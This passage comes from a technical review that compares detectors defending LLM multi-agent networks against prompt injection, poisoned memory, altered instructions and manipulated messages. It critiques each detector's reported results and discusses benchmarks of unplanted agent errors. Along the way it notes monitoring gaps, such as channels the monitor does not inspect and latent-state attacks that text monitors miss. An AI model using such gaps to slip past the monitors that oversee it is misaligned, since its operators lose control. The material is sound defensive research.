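Simulating communication improved SAIGuard's detection on PoisonRAG, although the detector already caught nearly all hazardous messages without it. With the simulation, SAIGuard found 99.0% of hazardous messages, and 98.4% of the messages it flagged were hazardous. Without it, the figures were 96.7% and 95.2%, so the simulation removed about two thirds of the errors.

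### Results against six other defences

The main experiments use eight GPT-4o-mini agents and three attack instances. The comparison includes G-Safeguard, BlindGuard, XG-Guard and three general methods for finding unusual nodes. DOMINANT flags nodes with large reconstruction errors, while PREM and TAM flag nodes that fit poorly with their neighbours. Each cell gives the network's accuracy and then the attack success rate, as percentages averaged over a chain, tree, star and random graph. The network counts as correct if at least half its agents are correct.

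| Defence | Altered instructions, GSM8K | Tool outputs, InjecAgent | Poisoned memory, PoisonRAG | Altered messages, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.6 / 19.3 | 40.2 / 54.1 | 52.7 / 51.2 | 77.7 / 14.0 |
| DOMINANT | 84.6 / 17.9 | 46.6 / 52.3 | 57.7 / 48.8 | 83.1 / 3.8 |
| PREM | 84.7 / 17.0 | 50.3 / 38.8 | 62.1 / 46.8 | 83.4 / 3.4 |
| TAM | 84.9 / 16.7 | 46.7 / 45.1 | 66.7 / 43.0 | 83.2 / 4.3 |
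| G-Safeguard | 87.3 / 9.4 | 66.9 / 18.1 | 77.8 / 39.7 | 86.1 / 2.3 |
| BlindGuard | 86.0 / 12.5 | 55.0 / 28.1 | 75.2 / 39.8 | 88.1 / 0.8 |
| XG-Guard | 87.0 / 9.1 | 68.2 / 17.5 | 78.4 / 39.0 | 87.0 / 0.5 |
| SAIGuard | 88.0 / 8.5 | 88.2 / 9.6 | 94.3 / 3.4 | 89.0 / 0.0 |

SAIGuard has the best average in every column, but most of its lead in attack success rate comes from poisoned memory, and that lead is probably due to counting the attackers' own answers. Most of the rates for this attack are exact multiples of 1/320, which is consistent with 40 questions answered by all eight agents, attackers included. Three of the eight agents, or 37.5%, are attackers, so a defence that cuts them off without changing their answers can hardly bring the rate below 37.5%. G-Safeguard, BlindGuard and XG-Guard all end just above that figure.

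If the three attackers always gave the false answer, about 22% of honest agents were misled without a defence, 3% with G-Safeguard and 2% with XG-Guard. The first two figures are close to the 22.8% and 3.9% that Miao and colleagues measured. Pruning therefore seems to have protected the honest agents about as well as SAIGuard did. *SoK* (2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of agent networks, warns that attack success rates from different benchmarks may count different events, and the same problem seems to arise here within one table.

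SAIGuard still has a real advantage in this test because it prevents the targeted agents from being compromised, so their answers can help the group. With three agents always wrong, four of the other five must be right for the network to succeed, whereas with all eight working normally, any four correct answers are enough. However, SAIGuard checks the malicious input itself, while the detectors it was compared with check only the resulting replies. An order to defend a false answer is easier to recognise than a well-argued reply, and SAIGuard would lose the advantage of checking the input if an agent had been compromised before monitoring began.

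The tool attack gives better evidence because its success rate counts only agents that are not attackers. SAIGuard reduced that rate to 9.6%, compared with 17.5% for XG-Guard, and accuracy was 20 points higher. These figures appear to come from about 40 cases per topology, but SAIGuard had the lowest rate in all four topologies.

Against altered instructions, SAIGuard's average lead over XG-Guard is less than one percentage point. G-Safeguard did better than SAIGuard in the star (7.1% versus 10.2%) and the random graph (7.5% versus 8.9%). This test used only GSM8K. A test on CSQA would be more informative because the attack does more damage there.

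Shi and colleagues also ran SAIGuard with DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-30B-A3B agents, and report consistently low attack success rates with these models. They also compared it with XG-Guard and no defence in larger chains, trees and stars of 20, 50 and 80 agents. SAIGuard had the lowest attack success rate at every size.

### Delay and added computation

In a debate with fixed rounds, SAIGuard acts only slightly earlier than G-Safeguard, which can cut off attackers before the other agents read the attackers' opening replies. Timing matters more when agents use tools, because an agent can read a hidden instruction and send an email within the same turn. A check at the end of the round is then too late to stop the email.

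A defender can also intervene before the agents exchange any messages. *Before Agents Speak* (2026) estimates which agent is most likely to cause a failure, then either removes that agent's outgoing links or makes it a cautious expert that checks the others' work. The second option keeps the agent useful, but neither option can respond to an attack that arrives later.

SAIGuard holds every message until an embedding model with 0.6 billion parameters and a small graph network have processed it. Shi and colleagues don't report how long this takes, but it should need little computation compared with generating a language model's reply. If agents communicate in fixed rounds, SAIGuard can check all the messages in a round together. Without rounds, it would need a separate simulation whenever a message arrived. TopoSHIELD can analyse the conversation without delaying messages, but an attack can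 then spread until TopoSHIELD cuts the link. Rewriting a suspect message in SAIGuard also requires another call to the language model, which cutting a link doesn't.

### The harm done by a false alarm

A false alarm in SAIGuard usually blocks one message, or adds one extra call if the sender rewrites it. In TopoSHIELD, a false alarm removes a link and blocks every later message on it, unless the system restores the link. Isolating a group by mistake can do much more damage. If eight agents form two groups of four joined by one pair of links, wrongly isolating one group splits the network in half.

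But a rewritten message may not solve the problem. If SAIGuard flags an honest reply for making a correct but unusual argument, the sender will probably repeat it.

If three of every eight messages in the PoisonRAG test were hazardous, SAIGuard's precision and recall would imply a false positive rate of about 1%. With the same recall and false positive rate, if only one message in 100 were hazardous, about half the messages SAIGuard blocked would be honest.

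A less accurate checker could do far more harm. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gosmar, 2025) tested a language model as a message checker on 500 attacks and 500 harmless messages. The model reached an F1 of 0.86 but wrongly flagged 11% of the harmless messages. Eight agents produce 24 replies in three rounds, so that rate would mean two or three false alarms per question even without an attacker.

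### Fixed rounds and complete monitoring

SAIGuard doesn't strictly need fixed rounds, because it can check one message at a time, but its simulation gives every agent one update per layer. In an asynchronous network, one agent might reply five times while another is still working, so two layers would no longer correspond to any particular stretch of conversation. An agent's memory could also change while SAIGuard was checking a message against its old state. TopoSHIELD has a related problem, since measuring change over time requires observations with a meaningful order and spacing. The published results don't cover either system running without common rounds.

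Both systems also need a current map of which agents can write to which. SAIGuard additionally needs each agent's role, memory and history, and it must control every channel to stop messages in time. If agents can exchange information through a shared file that SAIGuard doesn't inspect, a false claim can bypass the check. TopoSHIELD could still detect the effects in later messages, but cutting the visible links wouldn't stop agents from using the file. *SoK* points out that changing the links also doesn't remove manipulated evidence that an agent has already stored.

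Some agents exchange internal numerical states instead of text, which leaves no messages to inspect. Wang, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), including several of TopoSHIELD's developers, studied such agents. They reactivated the effects of an attack through these states during otherwise clean runs, without reusing any adversarial text, and performance fell substantially. The damage was greatest when they altered the stored states that one agent passes to the next. A monitor that checks only text would not detect these changes.

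## Tests in which graph detectors lose to signals from inside the model

The defences described so far work mainly from the text that agents read and write. Two papers from the machine learning conference ICML 2026 instead use numbers from inside the language model, and in both, graph detectors did much worse than these signals. Xu and colleagues measure how far an agent's internal state is from normal, while Zhang and colleagues measure how sure a model was of the words it chose. Both signals are useful, but some of their advantage may come from how the comparisons were set up.

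### Distance from normal activations

As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every word or word fragment. AcMAS, the system that Xu and colleagues built, uses the last layer's activations at the end of an agent's reply. It first averages the activations from clean runs to get a prototype of normal behaviour:

μ = (1/M) Σ hₘ / ‖hₘ‖

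M is the number of recorded replies, hₘ is the list of activations for one of them, and ‖hₘ‖ is its length. An agent's anomaly score is its cosine distance from the prototype:

δᵢ = 1 − cos(hᵢ, μ)

AcMAS flags an agent if its score exceeds 0.12. Suppose there were only two activations and the prototype were (1, 0). An agent with activations of (4, 1) has a cosine similarity of 0.97 and a score of 0.03, so AcMAS does not flag it. An agent with (4, 3) has a similarity of 0.80 and a score of 0.20, so AcMAS flags it.

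AcMAS's score doesn't depend on the links between agents or on the rest of the group, and its F1 stayed above 0.90 with up to half the agents compromised. BlindGuard compares agents with one another and needs an honest majority.

The prototype needs only clean runs, and about 50 were enough. But Xu and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest F1 on data with labelled compromised agents, so AcMAS still relies on some labelled attacks.

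### When agents don't work in rounds

Xu and colleagues ran networks of gpt-oss-20b agents first in fixed rounds and then asynchronously, with each agent acting when its inputs were ready. They kept the roles, links and attacks the same. The next table gives the results for disguised prompt injections on CSQA, first with rounds and then without.

| Detector | F1 | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | AUROC |
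|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-Safeguard | 0.74 / 0.46 | 0.72 / 0.42 | 0.82 / 0.55 | 0.20 / 0.45 | 94% / 71% |
| BlindGuard | 0.58 / 0.35 | 0.55 / 0.31 | 0.63 / 0.42 | 0.30 / 0.52 | 82% / 55% |
| AcMAS | 0.95 / 0.94 | 0.96 / 0.95 | 0.95 / 0.94 | 0.04 / 0.05 | 99% / 99% |

Without rounds, G-Safeguard flagged 55% of the compromised agents and 45% of the honest ones, which is little better than flagging half the agents at random. Its AUROC was 71%, so its scores did partly separate the two groups, and a different threshold might have worked better. Xu and colleagues don't say whether they tuned the other detectors' thresholds as they tuned their own.

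Over all five datasets, G-Safeguard's average F1 fell from 0.71 to 0.43. The fall looks larger in the paper's abstract, which reports an F1 for graph detectors of 0.72 with rounds and 0.38 without. The 0.72 is close to G-Safeguard's score alone, but the 0.38 matches the average of G-Safeguard and BlindGuard.

Xu and colleagues explain why missing rounds hurt a graph neural network by citing *Graph Neural Networks Gone Hogwild* (Solodova, Richardson and colleagues, 2024), which studies networks whose nodes update at different times. The earlier four-agent chain shows the problem. The agents start with the values 1, 1, 9 and 1, and each agent's new value is half its own value plus half its neighbours' average.

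| Order of updates | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| C, D, B, A | 1.5 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| A, B, D, C | 1 | 3 | 6.5 | 5 |

The starting numbers and the links are the same in every row, but an agent that updates late uses neighbours' values that have already changed. If a detector is trained only on simultaneous updates, its weights don't fit the other rows. Solodova and colleagues show that the resulting errors can become arbitrarily large. They also describe graph networks that reach the same result in any update order, but the kind of attention network that G-Safeguard uses isn't one of them.

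This only partly explains G-Safeguard's results. G-Safeguard runs in one place, so it can still update all its nodes together. The messages it receives are more likely to be the problem. If one agent has replied five times and another only once, the graph compares a late revision with an opening answer. It can also link an agent to a message that the agent hasn't read yet. Retraining on asynchronous conversations might help, and so might recording which messages each reply used, as PropGuard does. Xu and colleagues don't report trying either.

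The graph detectors' results also vary widely between runs. With rounds, G-Safeguard's false positive rate on CSQA has a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.33. A detector that flagged no honest agents in three runs out of four and 80% of them in the fourth would have similar figures, so few runs may have had a rate near the mean. G-Safeguard's F1 also has a standard deviation of 0.33, compared with 0.03 for AcMAS. Xu and colleagues varied the share of compromised agents from zero to 40%, which could explain some of the spread, but they tested AcMAS across the same range.

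Still, the drop in G-Safeguard's F1 in asynchronous networks is unlikely to be chance, since it was 0.27 to 0.29 on every dataset. The drops are surprisingly similar, given the three kinds of attack and the large variation between runs.

Xu and colleagues ran all the competing detectors themselves. When agents communicated in rounds, BlindGuard's average AUROC was 80%, close to the 79% in its original tests, which suggests that they ran it properly. There is no comparable check for the asynchronous results.

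### The cost of isolating specialists

Pruning did the most damage in the network of five specialists, which answered questions from the HotPotQA dataset. Only 68% of runs finished when G-Safeguard was used, and 66% when BlindGuard was used. Xu and colleagues describe this as a fall from 96%, but that is the rate with AcMAS, and they report no rate for an undefended network.

A better comparison keeps AcMAS's detector and changes only the response to flagged agents. Correcting them gave a completion rate of 0.98, and isolating them gave 0.68. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from removing specialists, even when the detector flags them correctly. But the isolating version has exactly the same completion rate and attack success rate (0.15) as G-Safeguard. G-Safeguard missed about four times as many compromised agents and wrongly flagged about five times as many honest ones, so one pair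 of figures may be a copying error.

A completed run can still end with a wrong answer, so Xu and colleagues also measured the percentage of correct answers.

| Dataset | No attack | Attack, no defence | G-Safeguard | BlindGuard | AcMAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA | 98.9 | 16.1 | 78.9 | 73.5 | 98.6 |
| GSM8K | 82.8 | 9.0 | 63.9 | 58.1 | 81.3 |
| HotPotQA | 62.1 | 4.4 | 35.5 | 33.2 | 61.9 |

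G-Safeguard recovered about three quarters of the lost accuracy on CSQA and GSM8K, but only 54% on HotPotQA. Isolating specialists can reduce accuracy, but in this test it was still far better than doing nothing about the attack.

### Can correcting activations restore an answer?

Instead of isolating a flagged agent, AcMAS moves its activations towards the prototype and has the model write the reply again:

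corrected hᵢ = hᵢ + λᵢ (μ − hᵢ)

λᵢ = (δᵢ − 0.12) / (0.35 − 0.12), limited to between 0 and 1

A score of 0.235 gives λ = 0.5, which moves the activations halfway to the prototype. At 0.35 or above, the prototype replaces them completely.

In one printed case, the network must name the country where the author of *The Lord of the Rings* was born. The first agent identifies Tolkien, the second looks up his birthplace, and the third names the country. The second agent's memory has been poisoned to give the birthplace as England, so the network answers "England". If a defence isolates that agent, the third receives no birthplace. With AcMAS, the second agent again gives the correct birthplace, Bloemfontein, and the network answers "South Africa".

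It isn't clear how the correction achieves this. The last layer's activations directly determine the probabilities for the next word. The prototype is an average over replies to many questions, so it can't contain the name of Tolkien's birthplace. If the prototype replaced the activations completely, the model would have the same probabilities for the next word whatever the question. A partial correction might weaken the false record's influence enough for the model to use what it learned in training, but this would work only for facts the model already knows. Xu and colleagues don't compare the correction with asking the agent again without the poisoned record, so their results don't show how much of the recovery comes from changing the activations.

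### What the activations may reveal

AcMAS may partly be detecting that an agent has received an attack, rather than that the attack has changed its reasoning. In the memory test that Xu and colleagues print, compromised agents get extra passages to read and instructions that differ from those of honest agents. An agent's activations can reflect these differences even if it ignores the false content.

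Sinha (2026), in *Exposure Is Not Commitment*, separated these two possibilities for single agents that read tool results containing hidden instructions. One detector, trained on unsafe runs versus all others, compared activations with averages, much as AcMAS does. It distinguished attacked agents that behaved safely from agents never attacked with an AUROC of 100%. But among attacked agents, its AUROC for identifying those that obeyed was only 63%.

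When Sinha trained detectors only on attacked agents, the best activation detector reached 85%, and a simple classifier based on word frequencies in the visible text did equally well. For this task, the choice of training examples mattered more than access to the model's activations.

Two other studies had similar results. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, trained a detector that recognised screens with a malicious banner almost perfectly. In a small test, it couldn't reliably tell that banner from one with gibberish in the same place. Fomin, David and LeVi, in *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, found that activations revealed a prompt's subject area with an AUROC of 99.9%, but the best detector of future behaviour reached only 80%.

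AcMAS's own results also depend on the task. With a prototype built from 100 CSQA runs, it flagged every honest agent on InjecAgent. Adding 200 clean InjecAgent runs to the prototype reduced the false positive rate to 16%. Xu and colleagues estimate that a new prototype would need only 50 to 100 clean runs. Those are easy to collect for a known task, but in a network that receives unfamiliar tasks, AcMAS could raise many false alarms before anyone updates the prototype.

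Detecting exposure to an attack is still useful. But if the main clue is a change to an agent's instructions, an operator could find it by comparing the instructions with the original copy, without needing activations.

### Confidence from word probabilities

Zhang and colleagues use a simpler internal signal. A language model writes one token at a time, a word or word fragment, after giving every possible token a probability. Entropy measures how evenly the model spread these probabilities:

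H = −Σ p log p

If one token has a probability of 98% and another has 2%, the entropy is 0.10. If each has 50%, it is 0.69. Most tokens in a sentence are easy to predict, so Zhang and colleagues average only the highest entropies in a message. For a message with entropies of 0.0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.7, the highest two average 0.6, while all five average 0.28. They then convert this average into a confidence score that falls as entropy rises.

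Confidence in this sense differs from a confident tone. An attacker can sound certain, as instructed, while the model's probabilities remain spread out, perhaps because the model would otherwise have argued for another answer.

The defence can withhold messages whose confidence score is below a threshold, or it can attach the score to each message and tell the other agents to give less weight to uncertain ones. Both methods take effect before other agents read the message, and neither permanently removes an agent. Barbi, Yoran and Geva, in *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration*, also monitor agents before they act, in settings such as a game that any agent can end with a premature guess.

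The next table shows the percentage of MMLU questions that groups of Llama-3.1-8B agents answered correctly under the ordinary kind of attack, in which attackers openly argue for a wrong answer.

| Defence | No attack | Ordinary attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0 | 21.4 |
| GUARDIAN | 67.0 | 34.2 |
| G-Safeguard | 68.0 | 42.4 |
| Confidence | 68.0 | 62.4 |

Detecting compromised agents by confidence prevented nearly all the damage, while G-Safeguard prevented about half. The accuracies are multiples of 0.2 percentage points, which is consistent with 500 answers per test. With that many answers, a 20-point lead is too large to be due to chance.

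Zhang and colleagues also measured how well each signal separated attackers from honest agents. In the first round of the ordinary attack, a score based on embeddings reached 0.94 and confidence reached 0.91, so the lead doesn't come from a better signal. The information was available in the text, but G-Safeguard and GUARDIAN didn't make full use of it, possibly because of their thresholds, their training or the timing of their pruning. A fairer test would also use the embedding score to decide which messages to withhold.

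Zhang and colleagues ran both graph detectors themselves, using the developers' recommended settings where available. G-Safeguard did much better in its original MMLU tests, where it brought networks back to roughly their starting error rate. Those tests used larger models, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean the rerun was faulty, but the 20-point lead may not hold elsewhere.

The confidence signal also weakens over the rounds. Without withholding, its separation score fell from 0.91 in the first round to 0.86 in the third, while the embedding score fell from 0.94 to 0.90. Early withholding slowed the decline, leaving confidence at 0.89 and embeddings at 0.92 in the third round. Both signals weaken sooner in dense networks.

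A confidence filter could also withhold a correct answer to a difficult question, because an honest agent may be unsure of it. It could miss an agent that repeats false information from a document in good faith, since that agent may have no reason to be uncertain. Zhang and colleagues gave all their attackers altered instructions, so their results don't show how well a confidence filter would work against poisoned memory.

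### Honest disagreement can look like an attack

Zhang and colleagues also measured the average cosine distance between message embeddings under the ordinary attack.

| Pair of messages | Distance |
|---|---|
| Two honest agents with the same answer | 0.114 |
| Two honest agents with different answers | 0.198 |
| An attacker and an honest agent | 0.236 |

Honest agents that disagree are 0.084 farther apart than those that agree, which is about two thirds of the extra distance between attackers and honest agents. A detector that looks for distant messages may therefore be partly detecting disagreement.

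In some groups, an honest agent that disagrees could even look more suspicious than an attacker. This could happen in a network with three attackers, four honest agents that agree, and one honest agent with a different answer, if the attackers' messages are as similar to one another as those of the honest agents that agree.

| Agent | Average distance from the other seven |
|---|---|
| Honest, agrees with three others | (3 × 0.114 + 0.198 + 3 × 0.236) / 7 = 0.178 |
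| Attacker | (2 × 0.114 + 5 × 0.236) / 7 = 0.201 |
| Honest, disagrees | (4 × 0.198 + 3 × 0.236) / 7 = 0.214 |

A detector that flags the agent farthest from the others would pick the honest one that disagrees. A trained detector such as G-Safeguard can also recognize attackers by their persuasive tone, but only while they keep writing that way. Zhang and colleagues confirmed that embedding detectors do worse when false messages resemble honest ones.

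### Access to the model

Graph detectors such as G-Safeguard need only the agents' messages and links, so they work with any model. AcMAS also needs the model's activations, which in practice means running an open-weight model. Xu and colleagues argue that AcMAS still covers an important group of agents, because organisations often handle private data with local models and send only other tasks to commercial services. But AcMAS can't check the agents that run on those services. Networks that mix open-weight models need a separate prototype for each model, and Xu and colleagues haven't tested such networks.

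Token probabilities are easier to obtain than activations, but many services don't provide them. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues found in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) that only 23% of the reachable models on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned any. These services gave probabilities for only the 5 to 20 most likely tokens, so a defender could only approximate the entropy of the full distribution.

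Access to token probabilities is worse for several newer commercial models. According to O'Reilly's *Don't Blame the Model*, OpenAI doesn't provide them for its GPT-5 models, and Anthropic has never provided them. A user's post on Google's developer forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash don't return them either, although Gemini 2.5 Flash did. Zhang and colleagues could test their method on a commercial model because they used GPT-4o-mini, an older model that returns token probabilities.

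## Do the detectors work on errors nobody planted?

Most of the tests so far plant an attacker and check whether the detector finds it. In ordinary use, a network may fail because an honest agent misreads a document or gets a calculation wrong. Ma and colleagues cite failure rates of 41% to 87%, even for leading multi-agent frameworks. An honest agent has no instructions to persuade anyone, so its messages may lack the persuasive tone that reveals an attacker. GUARDIAN's hallucination test included such mistakes, but only in quiz debates. Two benchmarks from 2026, MAADBench and CatchBench, use longer tasks in which agents fail on their own.

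### Escape rooms that label their own errors

The tasks in MAADBench are simulated escape rooms. To solve a puzzle, the agents must find the real clue among fake ones, solve the mathematics or programming problem in it, find the instrument that its hint describes, and change that instrument's reading by the answer.

In one room, the clue contains two short programs, and the answer is a change of 1,000,016 kelvin. The hint points to a thermometer. One thermometer reads 88°C, and another reads −218°C in a room that feels comfortable, so the second must be a fake. A change of one kelvin equals a change of one degree Celsius, so adding the change to 88°C gives the correct new reading of 1,000,104°C.

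Four agents share the work. An observer picks out clues and instruments, a clue solver works out the answer, and an item manager calculates the new reading. In the hardest rooms, a planner also chooses the order of the puzzles, because solving one can permanently lock another. Each agent passes its output to the next.

The program that generates a room has the correct output of every step, so it can label each action as right or wrong without human help. This makes the benchmark cheap to repeat when new models appear. Generating all 5,200 runs cost $394.

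Nobody altered the agents' instructions, memory or tools. But the rooms contain deliberate traps, so some of the errors are honest mistakes caused by misleading material.

The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-4.1 or DeepSeek-R1. Claude Opus 4.8 did best but solved only 48% of the rooms, and GPT-4.1 solved 17%. For the detection tests, Ma and colleagues used 17,180 labelled actions, of which 19.68% were wrong.

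### Scores with and without labels

Ma and colleagues compared 25 detection methods. The graph-based ones received a graph with the agents as nodes and their outputs attached to the links. The language models read the full record of a run. The remaining methods received a list of features for each action, such as its length, its response time and an embedding of everything the agents had written so far. Each method scored individual actions, whereas G-Safeguard and BlindGuard were designed to score agents.

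The next table gives AUROCs as percentages. The last column averages the separate AUROCs for the seven kinds of action, such as choosing a clue or calculating a reading. Some kinds had few errors, so small differences in that column mean little.

| Method | Learned from | All actions | Within one kind of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlindGuard | Correct actions only | 42 | 47 |
| TAM | Correct actions only | 42 | 44 |
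| DOMINANT | Correct actions only | 70 | 45 |
| G-Safeguard | A few labelled errors (5%) | 80 | 67 |
| G-Safeguard | All labels | 83 | 71 |
| Random forest | All labels | 86 | 74 |
| XGBoost | All labels | 88 | 78 |
| Gemma 4 31B, a language model | No examples | 59 | 64 |
| Gemma 4 31B, a language model | Six examples | 63 | 71 |

G-Safeguard did much better than guessing, but random forest and XGBoost, two standard methods that combine many decision trees, did even better without using a graph. Ma and colleagues conclude that it matters whether a detector is designed for multi-agent systems. Their results only weakly support this, since one of the two detectors designed for such systems did worse than general methods and the other did worse than guessing.

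BlindGuard probably scored low because it looks for agents that differ from the group. In an escape room each agent has a different job, so even honest agents write very different things.

A detector can also have a good AUROC and still flag few errors. Judging from the reported accuracies, G-Safeguard flagged about half of the wrong actions and 5% to 7% of the correct ones when trained on all the labels. When it was trained on only 5% of the labelled errors, its AUROC fell by less than four points, but it flagged only about a fifth of the wrong actions. A lower threshold would have caught more errors but raised more false alarms.

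The best method that used no labels was a small Gemma model, with an AUROC of 60%, 28 points below XGBoost. Ma and colleagues compare this with a gap of about 20 points in an established benchmark on ordinary tabular data.

Training on correct actions only, as BlindGuard and DOMINANT do, is also harder here than in the attack experiments, where a developer can record clean conversations by not adding an attacker. When errors arise on their own, someone has to check that every action in the training data was right. If the task has no automatic answer key, people would have to do that checking.

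### Recognising a hard step instead of a mistake

DOMINANT's AUROC falls from 70% to 45% when it compares only actions of the same kind. Its overall score therefore seems to come from distinguishing kinds of action, some of which fail far more often than others.

| Kind of action | Share that went wrong |
|---|---|
| Calculating the new reading | 43% |
| Calling a unit-conversion tool | 38% |
| Solving the clue | 24% |
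| Choosing the next puzzle | 13% |
| Finding the instrument | 8% |
| Choosing the clue | 4% |
| Checking whether the puzzle is solved | 0.5% |

A rule that ignored every message and used only these failure rates as scores would have an AUROC of about 79% if all seven kinds of action were equally common. That is close to G-Safeguard's 80% to 83%. G-Safeguard does detect more than the kind of action, because it still reaches 71% within a single kind. But much of its overall score could come from separating hard steps from easy ones.

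An operator can use that knowledge to decide where to add a second check, but it is a poor reason to cut off an agent. The item manager would look suspicious in every run just because it has the hardest job.

The way Ma and colleagues split their data may also inflate the trained detectors' scores. They put a random 80% of the actions in the training set and the rest in the test set, so actions from one run could end up in both. The features include an embedding of all the earlier text in the run, so a detector could learn to recognise a run that had already gone wrong. Testing the detectors on whole rooms kept out of the training data would be stricter.

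### Each model fails in its own way

The five backbone models made different mistakes. DeepSeek-R1 chose the right clue only 46% of the time, compared with 98% for GPT-5.4. But in planning, DeepSeek-R1 made no errors, while GPT-5.4 chose wrongly in 34% of cases. A detector trained on one model's errors may therefore rely on the wrong signs in another.

Errors were generally easiest to detect in the DeepSeek-R1 runs and hardest in the GPT runs. The AUROC of Gemma 4 31B with six examples varied by nearly 38 points between backbones. The AUROC of detectors trained on labels varied much less, but their training data included all five backbones, so the result doesn't show how well they would work on a new one. XG-Guard's poor results with GPT-5-mini agents suggest that detectors can do much worse on a backbone they weren't trained on.

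Planning errors were the hardest to detect, with an average AUROC of 51% across the methods. Solving the wrong puzzle first looks sensible at the time, so the planner's message may not look unusual. The harm appears only when a later puzzle turns out to be locked.

### Finding where an error began

One wrong action often causes others. If the observer picks a fake clue, the clue solver solves the wrong problem and the item manager calculates the wrong reading. Ma and colleagues looked at puzzles with several errors and measured what share of the errors at each position in the chain each detector flagged.

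| Detector | First error | Errors in between | Last error |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlindGuard | 4% | 6% | 24% |
| DOMINANT | 53% | 40% | 2% |
| G-Safeguard, few labels | 8% | 39% | 30% |
| G-Safeguard, all labels | 17% | 64% | 68% |
| Random forest | 41% | 68% | 67% |
| Average of all 25 methods | 29% | 47% | 29% |

Even with all the labels, G-Safeguard flagged the last error four times as often as the first. A defence that acted on these flags would usually cut off the agent that received a wrong value and leave the agent that produced it connected.

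Some steps are harder than others, which could explain much of this pattern. A chain often begins with a step that seldom fails and ends with calculating the new reading, the step that goes wrong most often. A detector that has learned these error rates would tend to flag the end of the chain. DOMINANT does the opposite, and its 53% for first errors may likewise reflect the kind of step it tends to flag, since it can't distinguish correct from incorrect steps of the same kind.

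A random forest found 41% of first errors using only text and timing, so these contain some of the information needed to find them. PropGuard, which traces a false claim back through the conversation, was not among the 25 methods tested. It might find more of the first errors, although its training also relied on planted attacks.

### Can run length explain the scores?

CatchBench includes a simpler test of whether a detector can tell that a finished run has failed. Zhao and colleagues used 376 runs from SWE-Gym, in which agents repair software, and 660 from tau-bench, in which they serve airline and retail customers. Half of the SWE-Gym runs and 55% of the tau-bench runs had failed without anyone planting a fault. Most of this work involves one agent with tools, so the nodes of the graph are the steps of a run, and the links show which steps depend on which.

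G-Safeguard and GUARDIAN were both tested in simplified form. The G-Safeguard version applies the supervised graph neural network to features of the run's structure. It gives the whole run a single score and does not identify individual agents or remove links. The GUARDIAN version reconstructs node features but omits link reconstruction and the information bottleneck.

The next table gives AUROCs as percentages. ECOD is a general outlier detector that uses neither labels nor a graph. The last two rows show models trained on labelled runs. The first uses a run's length and simple event counts, and the second fits a flexible curve to length.

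| Method | SWE-Gym | tau-bench |
|---|---|---|
| G-Safeguard, simplified | 82.8 | 62.6 |
| GUARDIAN, simplified | 76.7 | 54.2 |
| ECOD | 76.5 | 55.5 |
| Length and event counts, linear model | 66.3 | 61.9 |
| Length, flexible curve | 82.4 | 62.9 |

G-Safeguard's graph neural network scores 82.8% on SWE-Gym, but failed runs there tend to be shorter, and a curve fitted to run length (last row) does about as well. Zhao and colleagues calculated the last row slightly differently from the others. Calculated the same way as that row, G-Safeguard's AUROC on SWE-Gym is 81.6%. GUARDIAN did no better than ECOD.

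The links between steps contain some information. On tau-bench, adding a few hand-made measures of how steps depend on one another raised the AUROC by about 4.5 points over the flexible curve for length. The simplified G-Safeguard scored no higher than the curve, so it didn't benefit from this information.

These results are not a fair test of the original systems. G-Safeguard normally uses embeddings of the agents' messages, but the simplified version uses structural features instead. The original also compares agents in a conversation, while most of these runs have only one. The scores still show that passing information along a graph is not enough to detect ordinary failures, and that a high AUROC on natural errors should be checked against a crude baseline such as length.

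The general graph detectors also gave inconsistent results from one training run to the next. Zhao and colleagues trained DOMINANT 20 times on SWE-Gym, changing only the random starting values. Its AUROC averaged 63%, with a standard deviation of 16 points. An operator could therefore train the same detector twice on the same data and get one that works and one that does no better than chance.

Another test used 126 failed runs of multi-agent systems in which people had marked the decisive mistake. DOMINANT ranked the marked step first in 5% of runs, compared with 12% for choosing at random. GPT-5.5 picked it in 45% of runs by reading the record, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored 45% to 50%. The graph could add little because the records don't show which earlier steps an agent relied on, so Zhao and colleagues had to assume that every step depended on all the previous ones.

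### Inputs that have gone out of date

An agent can also fail by using outdated information. Suppose one agent reads a file, a second updates it, and the first then acts on the old version. Every message may look normal, and every statement may have been true when the agent wrote it. The graph could help here, because the fault lies in which version of the file a step depends on.

Labelled examples of such failures are scarce, so Zhao and colleagues planted some. They took real runs and redirected a step's link from the latest version of a file to an older one. But this left a trace in the graph that a simple rule could detect perfectly without analysing the fault. They then tried changing values in the tau-bench runs, which removed the trace, but found only 16 suitable places in six of the 660 runs. They therefore don't treat either version as evidence about detectors.

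Even with planted faults, detection during the run was poor. One method checked whether a step reached unusually far back compared with earlier steps in the same run. At a threshold that flagged 6.1% of clean runs, it also flagged 6.1% of faulty ones, which is no better than chance. Using the distance alone raised the share of faulty runs flagged to 12.2%. Zhao and colleagues didn't test G-Safeguard or GUARDIAN this way, so it remains unknown whether either can recognise an outdated input.

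### A shared simulator for planted attacks

*GAMMAF* (Mateo-Torrejón and Sánchez-Macián, 2026) addresses a different problem, the lack of a common test for graph detectors. Its open-source framework simulates debates between agents, plants attackers among them, and uses their known identities as labels for training and testing. Its measures include AUROC and attack success rate.

A common simulator could help settle disagreements between papers, such as the one over how well INFA-Guard resists the tool attack. If the two teams that tested it had used the same conversations and the same definition of success, the reason their results differ would be easier to find.

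GAMMAF is less useful for testing detectors on natural errors. Zhao and colleagues note that one of its measures also counts wrong answers that no attacker caused. But GAMMAF has no labels for outdated inputs or similar faults, so it can't score whether a detector recognises what went wrong. A good score would mainly show that the detector finds planted attackers in debates.

### Closer to real applications

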